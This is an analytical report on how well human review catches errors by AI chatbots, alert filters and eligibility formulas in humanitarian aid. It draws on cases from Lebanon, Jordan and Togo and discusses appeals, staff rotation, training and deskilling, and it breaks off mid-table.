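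IRC reports that the pilot systems met its quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%. It does not explain how it measured either figure or how many answers they cover. If productivity means answers per hour, a moderator who used to send 10 would now send 17, with about three and a half minutes for each instead of six. About four of the 17 drafts would be substandard, and she would have to repair them. Finding faults that often would probably help her stay attentive, but IRC does not report how many bad drafts moderators approved.

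The missing 25% is not necessarily an error rate. Signpost judges the quality of a chatbot answer on four dimensions:

- sensitivity to trauma
- a clear answer to the person's own concern
- safety
- honesty about what the service can do.

Signpost considered making accuracy a separate dimension but decided against it because it thought these four dimensions covered some of the other factors. IRC does not say whether the 75% came from this framework. If it did, a kind and clear answer might pass despite giving an out-of-date address, and a correct answer could fail for ordering the user about.

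### When the chatbot answers directly

IRC concluded from the pilots that its systems needed to recognise their own limits and to answer people directly only when proven reliable. It then built a platform for designing and testing AI agents. These agents have run in pilots in eight countries, where they support staff and, in some contexts, interact directly with users.

When a chatbot answers people directly, moderators supervise the system ("on the loop") instead of approving each answer ("in the loop"), and software sends them the difficult cases. Signpost's 2025 roadmap lists safeguards planned for this step, including a risk assessment tool, standards for when the AI should defer to a moderator, and a "go/no-go" test before launch. Signpost also planned an automatic evaluator meant to cut the time people spend on evaluation by 80%.

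The roadmap describes plans but reports no results. IRC says it is rigorously evaluating the agents, but it gives no accuracy rate for direct answers and does not specify how reliable an agent must be before it can reply alone. In *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, Jeannie Annan (2026), IRC's chief research and innovation officer, argues that aid groups should use AI only with evidence, oversight and strict safeguards. IRC has described safeguards and oversight, but so far it has offered little evidence that the direct answers are right.

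*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested automatic tools that screen a chatbot's answers and found that they scored English and Farsi responses inconsistently under identical policies. A check that works in English could therefore miss a bad answer in Farsi. A chatbot can also change after approval. Access Now's *Buyer beware* describes an American non-profit whose chatbot began giving misleading and even harmful answers after a product update switched on unexpected AI features.

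Aid recipients who get answers directly from a chatbot are poorly placed to check them. Elrha's *AI-powered knowledge Chatbot (Norwegian Refugee Council)* describes a chatbot that the council developed to help its own staff find internal documents. An employee who doubts an answer can open the document. But a refugee new to a city may discover that a shelter's address is wrong only by walking there, and may never report the error to Signpost.

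Some problems need a person even if the chatbot's answer is perfect. *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026), an opinion piece in The National, describes a Rohingya refugee who was wrongly removed from a food register. The chatbot helped her by passing her case to a human who could put her back on the register.

### What reviewers can check, and when errors show

The three kinds of tool give reviewers different chances to find a mistake:

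| Output | What the reviewer can check it against | When an error is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis summary | Cited documents, other reports and local knowledge | Before publication if the reviewer looks beyond the draft, otherwise when field staff object or aid goes to the wrong place |
| Outbreak alert that is false | The article and official sources | Usually within days |
| Outbreak that the filter missed | Nothing on the screen | When the outbreak grows or another source reports it |
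| Chatbot draft for a moderator | Signpost's vetted articles | Before the answer goes out |
| Direct chatbot answer | The same articles, but only afterwards | When the person acts on it, and staff may never hear |

The timings are mostly inferences from how each tool works, since none of these organisations has measured them. The closest measurement is from the Robert Koch Institute, whose officers took a median of two days from the first capture of a signal to the report, including checks with official sources.

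Giving reviewers more time per output would help them catch errors in crisis summaries and moderated drafts, because they could open the sources. It would not help with outbreaks the filter missed or chatbot answers sent without review. To find those errors, staff have to search beyond what the filter shows them or reread answers that people have already received. By then, the outbreak may have spread, or someone may have spent a night without shelter.

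## Does a human check protect people wrongly refused aid?

A human check protects few of the people who are wrongly refused aid under an eligibility formula. Staff don't see the refused households, so they usually learn of a mistake only if the family appeals. After one large cut in Lebanon, appeals rarely restored aid. In 2026 the agencies that give refugees cash there ran a round with no appeals process.

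### From a survey to a list of recipients

In 2023 WFP was giving food parcels to 58,501 Lebanese households whose places were up for review, and funding cuts meant it planned to keep only 25,160 of them. Baliki, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, evaluated the cut for WFP. The selection worked roughly like this:

1. Interviewers surveyed about 3,500 households across Lebanon and recorded their spending, their diet and many other traits.
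2. Analysts used the survey to build a formula that predicts spending from the other traits, with 126 to choose from.
3. WFP collected the same traits, but not spending, from all 58,501 households, and the formula estimated what each one spent.
4. WFP ranked the households and kept the 43% that looked worst off.
5. A text message told each household whether its parcels would continue, and told those losing them how to appeal.

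Some programmes also send staff to visit households and check their details. A machine-learned score changes only the second step, where a more flexible model replaces ordinary statistics. Here is an invented formula of the simpler kind:

predicted monthly spending per person = $90 − $8 × (number of children) + $15 (if the family has a car)

Suppose families qualify if they score below $71, WFP's estimate of what a person in Lebanon needed each month. A family with three children and a car scores $81 and gets nothing. Without the car it would score $66 and qualify. If the family actually spends $60 per person and keeps the car to fetch water, the refusal is an exclusion error. A caseworker who checks the file won't see the error, because the file records the children and the car correctly and the arithmetic is right.

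UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) distinguishes errors in a household's data from errors in the design of the formula. A family can also miss out because the money has run out, which isn't strictly an error. Each problem needs a different remedy:

| Why a poor family gets nothing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Its data are wrong or old | Nobody recorded the father's new disability | A corrected record |
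| The formula misjudges it | It needs its car to fetch water | A home visit, or a better formula |
| The money runs out | It scores as poor, but poorer families fill every place | More money, or a place held back for appeals |

### Why wrong refusals escape review

Eligibility formulas miss many of the people they are meant to reach. *AllotNet* cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, in which every scheme missed at least 44% of its intended recipients. Machine learning has not solved the problem. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to look for the poorest 29% of households, and it missed 53% of them in a rural evaluation. A well-calibrated proxy means test would have missed about 37%, but Togo lacked the household registry to run one. The 37% figure is lower than any of the 42 schemes achieved, probably because it comes from a simulation.

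Staff can more easily find households that get aid they don't need than households wrongly refused it. In Jordan, WFP helped the government set up home visits with beneficiaries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023). Visitors can report a family that doesn't need the aid, which can lead to its removal from the list. But if they visit only people who already receive aid, they won't find families who should be added.

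Refused families therefore depend on appeals, which help only the families who file them. Suppose a formula leaves out 1,000 eligible households, 10% of them appeal, and half of the appeals succeed. Staff would admit 50 households and 950 would stay out. If every appeal succeeded, 900 would still stay out. Persuading half of the households to appeal would help more, because staff would admit 250 even if only half of the appeals succeeded.

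A manager in this example would see 100 appeals and 50 corrections, so the programme would look responsive. The appeals file wouldn't include the 900 households that didn't appeal. Some won't know that they can appeal, and others can't afford to. Human Rights Watch interviewed a Jordanian man who spent 5 dinars (about $7) on a bus and a shop's help just to apply for aid online.

### Jordan's Takaful programme

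Takaful is a Jordanian government programme that made regular cash payments to 120,000 households in 2022. The World Bank helped finance it, and Jordan's National Aid Fund runs it. The Fund first screens out households that don't meet basic conditions, such as living below the official poverty line. It can't afford to pay all the remaining households, so it ranks them using a formula with 57 indicators. Selected households get between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

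About 80% of the data comes from government records, and applicants supply the rest. Human Rights Watch found that the information from applicants could be wrong before any official saw it. Abdelhameed, a father of two, earned 250 dinars a month at a coffee shop and spent more than that, with some help from his siblings abroad. He could submit the online form only after lowering his expenses to match his income. The Fund denied that expenses had to match income, but confirmed that it limits how far they can exceed it, because many applicants had claimed high expenses and no income. Either way, a reviewer reading his form would see a family that could pay its bills.

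Other refusals came from the rules themselves. Owning a car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or more automatically disqualified a family. An older car only lowered the family's chances. Mariam, who lives in one of the country's poorest villages, lost her payments in 2022 and blamed the car her family used to carry water. The formula also counted only Jordanian citizens as household members, and Jordanian women, unlike men, cannot pass on citizenship. A woman with a foreign husband and three children could therefore count as a household of one even if her record was accurate, so correcting records would not help her.

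Rejected families received a notice saying they were "not among the poorest". The Fund would not disclose the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were for internal use and constantly changing. An applicant could therefore appeal without knowing whether the problem was her car, her electricity bill or a mistake in a government database. Human Rights Watch urged the government to publicise the right to appeal and hire more staff to handle appeals. The World Bank said the Fund was looking for ways to notify families before their payments stopped, which suggests that some had found out afterwards that they had lost their place.

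Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 36 of them with people who had applied to Takaful. The interviews show how the formula can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. Human Rights Watch asked the government to publish its findings on Takaful's error rates. The World Bank expected to release an evaluation of the formula in July 2023.

In its reply, the World Bank called Takaful "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty reduction programs" in Jordan. That could be true even if everything Human Rights Watch found is too, because a programme can send most of its money to poor people and still miss a large share of the poor.

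### Refugees in Lebanon

UNHCR and WFP jointly give cash to refugees in Lebanon. From 2016 they ranked Syrian families with a "desk formula", a proxy means test that used data UNHCR already held, without visiting them. In *Evaluation of the UNHCR/WFP Joint Action for Multipurpose Cash Assistance in Lebanon*, O'Callaghan, Trembley and colleagues (2023) judged the formula about as accurate as those in similar programmes elsewhere. Judging by the 42 schemes, it could still have missed nearly half of the families it was supposed to find.

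Ranking families by poverty was also unusually hard, because almost 90% of the refugees lived in extreme poverty by 2020. When nearly everyone is poor, a small error in the formula's score can move a family past thousands of others. Lack of money excluded even more people. The programme reached about 624,000 of some 1.5 million refugees in 2021, so even with a perfect formula it would have left out roughly 700,000 people in extreme poverty, although other programmes helped some of them.

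Refused families could appeal through a yearly process called the Grievance Redress Mechanism. Appeals had a real chance of success because UNHCR held back some places for them, so a family could be admitted without another losing its place. Staff could admit families that fitted profiles of need which the formula tended to miss. From 2022 the agencies also used these profiles in the initial selection.

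But the appeals process used the data on file without checking that they were up to date, as UNHCR and WFP acknowledge in their 2024 brief. A family could appeal because UNHCR's record left out a disability, and staff could then reject the appeal based on the same record. Refugees did get regular reminders to update their details. The brief also notes that the agencies' joint targeting team knew of no joint appeals process, in any country, that used home visits to reassess families outside the criteria. These appeals therefore gave the reviewer little of the independent information that meaningful oversight requires.

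WFP's *Targeting and Access to Assistance* states that Syrian families without monthly aid can appeal once a year, but its *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) tells refugees that no appeals process is available for the latest round, which covers June to August 2026. The agencies explain that the cycle is short, vulnerable families far outnumber the places, and the whole budget has been spent on the first list. They again selected families using a formula, along with information about conflict damage and protection risks.

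This argument has some merit. With a fixed budget, each place held back for appeals leaves one fewer on the first list. If the next family on the list is about as poor as a typical successful appellant, holding back the place gains very little. The argument fails for families ranked far down the list because of an incorrect record, since they may be much poorer than the last family accepted. The agencies periodically reassess families and might add some if more money arrives, but a three-month cycle could easily end before then.

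### What happened when half the families appealed

The most detailed figures on appeals come from the cut in food parcels, which affected Lebanese families, not refugees. Baliki and colleagues found that 52% of the 32,361 households whose parcels stopped after December 2023 lodged an appeal. Fewer than 1% of the appeals had succeeded by June 2024, and another 2% succeeded after July.

That is at most about 500 households, or 16 of every 1,000 that WFP cut off. In the invented example above, 50 of every 1,000 got back in, even though only a tenth appealed. The comparison is rough because the Lebanese group includes many families that the formula correctly ranked as less poor. But the two programmes fail at different points, since most families in the example never ask for help, while in Lebanon more than half asked and nearly all of them stayed out.

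The low success rate is a concern because there is good reason to doubt that all the refusals were right. WFP had randomly assigned each household to one of four methods of choosing who got aid. Three were proxy means tests, which predicted spending, diet, or a mix of measures. The fourth was a points system based on the signs of need that 28 local experts thought were most important. When Baliki and colleagues applied all four methods to every household, 61% of households qualified under some but not others. Some families therefore lost their food because they were randomly assigned to one method instead of another. The text message cited limited funding and did not mention the method, so these families could not raise this in an appeal.

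Appeals also did little to help staff identify which refusals were mistakes. Of the households that none of the four methods would have kept, 50% appealed, compared with 62% of those that three of the methods would have kept. The neediest families seem to have appealed somewhat more often, but an official with 17,000 appeals could not have identified them from the fact that they had appealed.

Losing the parcels harmed families. Six months later, they were eating less well, borrowing more and reporting worse mental health than comparable families who still got parcels, and the most vulnerable suffered most. Families whose appeals succeeded after July had gone at least six months without parcels. In their own brief, UNHCR and WFP advise agencies to answer appeals, as far as possible, before changing anyone's aid. Notice alone did not help much. The 960 households that WFP gave six months'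 notice ended up about as badly off as those given almost none.

### The case for scoring, and the price of checking

Agencies use formulas because they have to choose quickly among many people while their funding shrinks. *AllotNet* reports that humanitarian aid from the main donor governments fell by 35.8% in 2025, and that the year's humanitarian appeals raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. A desk formula let UNHCR and WFP rank refugees without visiting every household, and about 88% of the programme's money reached refugees as cash.

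Human judgement isn't obviously more accurate, either. In the parcel cut, 38% of the families rejected by the experts' points system had below-median wealth, against 30% for the proxy means tests, and more of the families it rejected appealed. The experts favoured visible signs of need, such as a woman heading the household or a member with a disability, and so missed poor families without them. Every method left out the same number of families, though not the same ones, and average wellbeing was much the same whichever method WFP used.

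A rough calculation for the parcel programme suggests that home visits could be worth the money. If a visit cost $32, the value of one parcel, and a typical household received two parcels a month, visiting all 58,501 households would cost as much as a year of parcels for about 2,400 of them, or a tenth of the programme's places. If the formula missed 44% of the roughly 25,000 families in need, it wrongly refused about 11,000. The visits would be worth their cost if they corrected about 2,400 of those refusals, which seems achievable.

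In a three-month cycle, the same visits would use up nearly 40% of the places and would have to correct almost every wrong refusal to be worthwhile. The visit cost is invented and the 44% is borrowed from other countries, but checking should still be a much better investment when a place lasts a year. Short-term funding would make checking hard for an agency to justify.

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to drop the ranking and move towards universal benefits for groups such as children and older people, whatever their income. The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars ($395 million) in its first year, less than 1% of GDP, and slightly more than 2% by 2035. The World Bank supports universal protection as a goal but says targeting the poor is one of the most cost-effective ways to fill gaps when budgets are tight. Universal benefits are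 a serious alternative for a government that can raise taxes, but an aid agency that depends on yearly donations can't promise a benefit to every child and will probably have to keep ranking people.

### Who answers for a wrong refusal?

Most of the organisations that had supported Takaful distanced themselves from its formula when Human Rights Watch sent them its findings on the programme. UNICEF replied that the government fully owned and ran the programme. WFP said it had no active or direct role in supporting the algorithm, USAID said it was not directly involved in setting it up, and UNHCR said it had no part in targeting decisions. The World Bank confirmed that it was helping the Fund refine the algorithm. These statements may all be accurate, but they leave a refused applicant with only the Fund to turn to, and the Fund would not tell her how it had weighed her case.

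In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology. She named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation.

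Her idea only partly fits these programmes, because nobody in them has a role like the pilot's. The refugee formula ranked families from a database, so no caseworker considered each refusal or could be blamed for it. A crumple zone is more likely where a programme adds a token reviewer, such as a caseworker who has to sign 400 refusals a day and whose name would be on every wrong one.

In Jordan and Lebanon, applicants are arguably the most exposed to blame. WFP tells refugees that they must report every birth, death, departure and new phone number, and that they may lose their aid if they don't. Jordanian applicants had to enter figures that the form would accept. If the data are wrong, the family appears to be at fault. Some families do give false information, and O'Callaghan and colleagues report that many in Lebanon described themselves as headed by a woman to get more aid. But a family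 is hardly to blame for wrong data if it reported lower expenses because the form required it.

A fairer division would follow what each party could have changed:

- A reviewer should answer only for refusals she was equipped to reverse.
- The agency should answer for the formula, the cut-off and the quality of its appeals process, since it chose them.
- A vendor should answer for faults in its software. McElhinney and colleagues, in the SAFE AI framework, tell agencies not to delegate responsibility for AI risks to their suppliers.
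- A donor should answer for the size of the budget and for whether it pays for checks. A donor that also helps to design the formula, as the World Bank did in Jordan, shares responsibility for its errors.

Under this division, the agency is responsible for most of the wrong refusals in Lebanon and Jordan, even where none of its staff made a mistake.

### Can communities correct the errors?

SAFE AI proposes keeping the "community in the loop", which means involving affected people from the decision to use AI through to monitoring after launch. McElhinney and colleagues also set out three rights for people affected by an AI system: to know that automation is involved, to understand how it shapes decisions about them, and to contest those decisions. These rights belong to communities as well as individuals, and the framework refers to a community's right to be consulted and to veto.

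Consultation could prevent some errors in a cash formula. Villagers in southern Jordan could have told the Fund that poor families there rely on cars to get water. If the Fund had then lowered the weight on cars, every family like Mariam's would have benefited, including those that would never have appealed, which an individual appeal can't achieve. But consultation doesn't help a woman whose own record is wrong. She needs to see the record, and an official must be able to change it and then reconsider her case.

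The design benefits aren't automatic. In Lebanon, the agencies' appeals process was supposed to draw on discussions with refugees to find new groups that needed help, but according to UNHCR and WFP's brief, it had made only limited use of them. O'Callaghan and colleagues found that the agencies made real efforts to understand refugees' concerns but acted on them unevenly, and that refugees felt unheard. Based on its own study in Lebanon, Development Pathways argues that efforts to improve targeting focus too much on formulas and too little on two-way communication.

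Explaining decisions to families also makes it easier for them to give false information. If they know that households headed by women score higher, more of them will claim to be headed by a woman. This is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, but not for telling a family nothing. UNHCR and WFP point out that when the criteria are few and public, families can check whether they qualify, which may reduce the number of appeals. The trial in Lebanon did not test this because WFP didn't tell families which criteria it had used, even though the points system was simple enough to explain.

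UNHCR and WFP's brief suggests one way for communities to correct individual errors. Field staff and community representatives would look for families that the formula had missed and appeal on their behalf, and a separate team would visit and assess those families. This would reach people who never appeal and give the reviewer evidence from outside the database. The agencies suggest it mainly for smaller operations, and they knew of nowhere that had tried it.

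The brief also advises against letting families request such a visit themselves, because too many would ask. This may be the only affordable way to run the visits, but it conflicts with SAFE AI's right to contest, because a family would need someone else to make the request. The brief warns that community representatives sometimes overlook or ignore marginalised people. If the formula missed a refugee who had fallen out with her representative, she would have no way to ask for a visit.

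## How do staff rotation, workload and thin training weaken oversight?

Staff rotation, heavy workloads and limited training probably weaken oversight by leaving reviewers without the knowledge or time to recognise a wrong output. A caseworker who arrived last week may have full authority to reverse a refusal but not know that poor families in the district keep cars to fetch water, or that such families have been wrongly refused before because of the formula.

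### How long staff stay

Many aid agencies move their international staff often, and for good reasons. An opinion piece in Medical Xpress (2017) describes strict policies of moving staff out of an acute emergency after three to six months, or every second year, so they can rest and alternate between more and less dangerous posts. Attacks killed 109 aid workers in 2015. UNHCR also requires its international professional staff to move between duty stations. Other staff leave. Most of the field staff whom the Dutch section of Médecins Sans Frontières sent on a first mission did not sign up for a second.

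In *Understanding and addressing staff turnover in humanitarian agencies*, a 2006 Humanitarian Practice Network paper based on more than 200 interviews, Loquercio, Hammersley and Emmens concluded that unplanned turnover harms learning and efficiency, and sometimes even an agency's capacity to continue existing programmes. The paper is still relevant, although they wrote it long before caseworkers had AI scores to review, and posting lengths may have changed since. Continuity has probably got worse recently, because UN agencies and charities shed thousands of jobs after donors cut aid in 2025. Someone who loses a job at short notice may leave before a successor arrives, and then nobody passes on what they had learned about the AI tool.

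### What a new reviewer does not know

New staff can lack four things that help reviewers catch errors. The first is local knowledge, which allowed the information unit in Myanmar to recognise propaganda in GANNET's sources. The second is knowledge of the tool's past failures. An analyst who had seen GANNET merge Gaza with the West Bank would check for that error in the next report, but her replacement would have no reason to. The third is feedback on their own decisions, without which they can't tell whether they accept too much or too little of the tool's output. The fourth is the standing to object, especially if they are on short contracts in an office where the other staff trust the tool.

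Feedback is the easiest of these to put numbers on. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 cases a day and 1% of the outputs are wrong. She meets an error about once a week, and on roughly four days in five there is nothing to catch. Suppose also that a quarter of the errors are ever reported back to her, and that one fault in the tool, such as its treatment of cars, causes a third of all its errors. These figures are invented, but they show how much a longer posting could teach her:

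| | Three months (60 working days) | One year (240 working days) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 12 | 48 |
| Wrong outputs she hears about | 3 | 12 |
| Chance that she hears of two or more errors caused by the fault | about 26% | about 91% |

The last row matters most because a reviewer usually needs to see at least two similar errors before she suspects a pattern. She probably wouldn't have seen them after three months, but almost certainly would have after a year.

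Delayed feedback makes short postings look even worse. If reviewers learn of an error 30 working days after it happens, the three-month reviewer can hear only about errors from the first half of her posting, so the number she can expect to hear of falls from three to 1.5. The one-year reviewer can still expect to hear of about ten.

A good handover would solve much of this problem. Four reviewers who each stay three months hear of 12 errors between them, as many as one person who stays all year. If each told her successor everything, the fourth would start knowing of nine errors. If half the knowledge were lost at each handover, she would start knowing of two or three, hardly better than if the tool were new.

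A reviewer who is unfamiliar with the area may also reject correct outputs, perhaps because she doesn't know that an odd-looking village name is genuine. Wrongly overriding 1% of the correct outputs would add about 12 mistakes in three months, so the total number of mistakes would not fall even if she caught all 12 of the tool's errors.

### Is the effect of rotation proven?

The claim that rotation weakens AI oversight is an inference, because neither the experiments in Pakistan and Sweden nor the clinic trials in Kenya and Nigeria compared newly arrived reviewers with reviewers who had spent a year with the same tool. Parts of it have some support: agencies rotate staff quickly, turnover harms learning, and the cases from Myanmar and Gaza suggest that some errors are visible only to people who know the place. The size of the effect is unknown, and so is how much reviewers improve as they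 hear about more errors.

Rotation may also help oversight. By the end of a year, the reviewer in the example has seen 4,752 correct outputs, enough to cause the carelessness that Sterz and colleagues warn about. A newcomer hasn't had time to become careless. Rotation also removes exhausted people from the job, and an exhausted reviewer may approve whatever is on the screen even if she knows the district well. So the longest posting isn't necessarily the best for oversight. But a newcomer's alertness is of limited use if she doesn't know what a wrong output looks like.

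### National staff know more but may decide less

Most aid workers come from the country they work in, and rotation policies for international staff don't apply to them. A national caseworker may have lived in the district for decades and worked under ten managers. She is therefore much better placed than they are to notice that a displacement figure is too low or that a family's score makes no sense.

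A national caseworker who recognises an error in an AI-generated list may have less power to correct it than the international manager who, in many offices, approves the final version. She has to persuade a manager who may have been in the country for only six weeks that a formula designed at headquarters is wrong. Whether she tries depends on her contract, her relationship with the manager and what happened to the last person who objected. It is hard to say how often these pressures prevent an override, because a caseworker who decides not to raise a doubt leaves no record.

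National organisations also lose staff, often to international ones. Start Network's *Putting the Charter4Change commitment to stop undermining national capacity into practice* gives the example of ECOWEB, a Philippine charity that lost nine trained humanitarian staff to international charities during two emergency responses between 2008 and 2011. This is one old case, but it shows that a local organisation can lose experienced reviewers in an emergency, just as its caseload rises. The aid effort may still benefit from their knowledge of the area, but their new employer may use a different AI tool or give them a job that doesn't involve checking one.

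### More cases and fewer people

Agencies often adopt AI because they are short of staff. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* attributes AI's spread to growing needs, shrinking funding, mounting reporting requirements and exhausted teams. If that is right, the agencies with the strongest reasons to use AI also have the least staff time to check it.

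Suppose three reviewers each spend five hours a day on 20 cases, or 15 minutes per case. If two of them lose their jobs and nobody replaces them, the third has 60 cases to review in the same five hours, or five minutes per case. That is enough time to read the file but not to telephone a family and ask about the car, and the file may be accurate even though the score is wrong.

One small benefit of her workload is that she might learn the tool's weaknesses faster, because she now encounters 36 wrong outputs in three months instead of 12. However, she has only a third of the time to use what she learns. A manager who looked only at her output would see one person doing the work of three and might reasonably conclude that the tool was a success.

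### What the surveys found

The best figures on training and policies come from two surveys that the Humanitarian Leadership Academy ran with Data Friendly Space, which owns GANNET. The Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) reports answers from 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories, collected in May and June 2025. The Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) covers the January 2026 follow-up, which had 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries.

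| Share of respondents | 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI tools for work | 93% | 95% |
| Use them daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| Have had training led by their organisation | 32% | 34% |
| Report a formal AI policy at their organisation | 22% | 23% |
| Consider themselves expert AI users | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Believe AI has led to better decisions | 38% | 54% |

Belief that AI improves decisions rose by 16 percentage points in about eight months, while the share with training from their employer rose by about two. Even in two random samples of this size, the changes in training and policies could easily be chance, but the rise in confidence is too large for that. It may be justified, since the tools have improved, but confidence that grows faster than training is worrying for oversight because staff who believe that AI improves their decisions have less reason to question it.

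The samples weren't random, because respondents chose to take part, and the first survey went out through the two organisations' networks, notably to users of Kaya, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's online training platform. The Academy acknowledges that respondents were probably more digitally literate and more positive about technology than aid workers in general. This may well inflate the figures for AI use. The effect on the training figures is less clear, since people may use Kaya precisely because their employer offers no training.

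The policy figures also count respondents, not organisations. If 50 employees of one large charity answered, its policy was counted 50 times. So the 23% doesn't show that 23% of organisations have a policy, although the Academy's later guide presents it roughly that way.

In 2026, 39% of respondents from UN agencies reported a formal policy, compared with 31% from international charities and 13% from local organisations. Staff of local organisations were the most likely to use AI every day. They are often closest to the families concerned, yet seem to have the least written guidance on when to check an output or whom to tell about a mistake.

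Training differed less between international and local charities. In the first survey, 33% of respondents from international charities and 38% from local ones said their organisation provided no training.

Without a policy, a team's knowledge of a tool can depend on one person. An interviewee at an international charity in Yemen told the Academy that AI had helped create a spreadsheet template for removing duplicate entries from a list of aid recipients. This was a sensible use, because it prevented some families from getting aid twice. The interviewee also kept the recipients' data out of the AI tool and taught colleagues how to use AI. But if the template were to treat two women with the same name as one person, its creator might know to check for that error, while a successor might not notice that one of the women was missing from the list.

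Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. Most interviewees from UN agencies and international charities would speak to the Academy only anonymously, and one said they weren't authorised to discuss AI on their organisation's behalf. There were only six interviews, so we can't infer much from them about how common this fear of speaking openly is. But an employee who can't admit to using a tool is unlikely to report its errors, so the next reviewer can't learn from them.

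Respondents mainly used commercial tools such as ChatGPT to write, translate, plan and summarise, which is quite different from reviewing an eligibility score. Fewer than 10% used AI for forecasting or satellite imagery. The surveys therefore measure general preparation for AI fairly well, but not how many of the people who check scores or outbreak alerts have been trained to do so.

### What the training covers

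Much of the available training is generic. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy found that it often prioritises building confidence over technical mastery and seldom fits the realities of aid work. A paper for ACCORD (2026), an Austrian centre that researches conditions in asylum seekers' home countries, lists a lack of AI literacy and undocumented use of AI tools among the most common problems in adopting AI.

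The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* shows what staff can learn from a short training guide. It warns them about automation bias, advises them to look harder at findings that seem surprising or suspiciously neat, and provides a checklist of 11 questions, such as whether an affected person can challenge the decision. This advice is useful for someone editing a crisis summary. But the guide doesn't explain how to interpret a score, a cut-off or a measure of uncertainty, and a wrong eligibility score may not seem surprising or suspiciously neat.

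An invented example shows why that skill matters. Suppose families qualify for cash if they spend less than $71 per person a month, and a formula predicts $73 for one family and $140 for another, so the programme refuses both. Suppose also that the predictions are typically off by about $25, with errors that follow a bell curve and are as likely to be high as low. The first family then has a 47% chance of actually being below the line, while the second has a chance of well under 1%. A reviewer who understands this will spend her time on the first family, but one who sees only two refusals won't know which family to visit, even if she is suspicious of AI in general.

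Alerts cause a similar misunderstanding. A tool might detect 90% of outbreaks and raise a false alarm in 5% of the weeks without one. If an outbreak starts in 1% of weeks, then over 1,000 weeks the tool will correctly flag nine outbreaks and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alerts will be right. An analyst who thinks "90%" means that nine in ten alerts are real will be confused when most are false, and may start ignoring them. If she had expected this, she could treat each alert as a reason to phone the clinic, which is probably the best use of the tool.

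Training of this kind might not be enough, because it is uncertain whether training improves error detection at all. The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of it. The surveys suggest that most aid workers have had much less preparation, and some of it doesn't cover the outputs they are supposed to judge.

### AI that arrives in a software update

Staff can't oversee an AI feature that they don't know they have. Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, drew on 70 interviews for the digital rights group Access Now and found that AI often enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons to software they already own. He distinguishes several routes, and the usual checks get weaker as the tool moves further from an ordinary purchase:

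| How the tool arrives | Usual process |
|---|---|
| The organisation buys or licenses it | Purchasing procedures |
| The organisation builds it, alone or with a partner | A mix of project management and purchasing |
| Staff start using it themselves | At most, IT controls on access |
| A supplier adds it in a major update | New terms, a privacy notice or an update notification |
| A supplier changes it in a minor update | An update notification |

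Even the first route has gaps. None of the organisations Coppi consulted had a specific official procedure for buying algorithmic systems. Many searched product descriptions for keywords, and often chose what to examine based on who had requested it. An order from the protection team, which works on threats to people's safety, was much more likely to get close scrutiny than one from an administrative office. Interviewees also said that suppliers and agencies each trusted the other to assess the risks, and that nobody was ultimately responsible for checking that an assessment existed or was any good.

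Suppose an agency bought case-management software five years ago to store families' records, and an update now adds coloured labels that rank the records by urgency. The update doesn't require a new purchase order, so no one searches the product description for "AI". The agency also assigns no one to check the labels, but caseworkers start opening the red files first. Within a year, rotation may have replaced everyone who remembers the software without the labels, and the new staff will see the ranking as a normal part of it.

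In the United States, the supplier Cass updated Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, so that it generated its own answers instead of using pre-written ones. According to Coppi, Cass maintained that the contract allowed the change, while the association's leaders said that nobody had told them about it and that they would not have approved it. A reviewer who had tested Tessa before the update would have had good reason to think it was still safe.

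It is less clear how often this happens in aid work. Coppi doesn't count the hidden features, and his interviewees with experience of buying software more often came across products sold as AI that contained none. Some experts told him that the sector had recorded no concrete harm from AI. Others replied that nobody systematically tracks such harm. Their objection is fair, because a caseworker who doesn't know that software ranked her files won't report a bad ranking as an AI error. The claim that these features usually arrive without an overseer is also an inference, drawn from the weak checks on updates, but it is quite a safe one because an agency can hardly assign someone to watch a feature it never noticed.

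An organisation that notices an update can't always refuse it, because refusing may mean losing the service. A small charity that depends on free software has little bargaining power.

### Losing skill by relying on AI

A reviewer needs some ability to do the task herself, or she has nothing to compare the output with, and regular use of AI may erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, which Sánchez summarises. The researchers examined 1,443 procedures that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before and three months after their clinics began using a detection tool routinely. The share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

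If AI caused the whole drop, six more patients in every 100 went home with an undetected growth. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study also wasn't randomised, so patients may have differed between the two periods, or doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months is too short to show whether the loss would last.

A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

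| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
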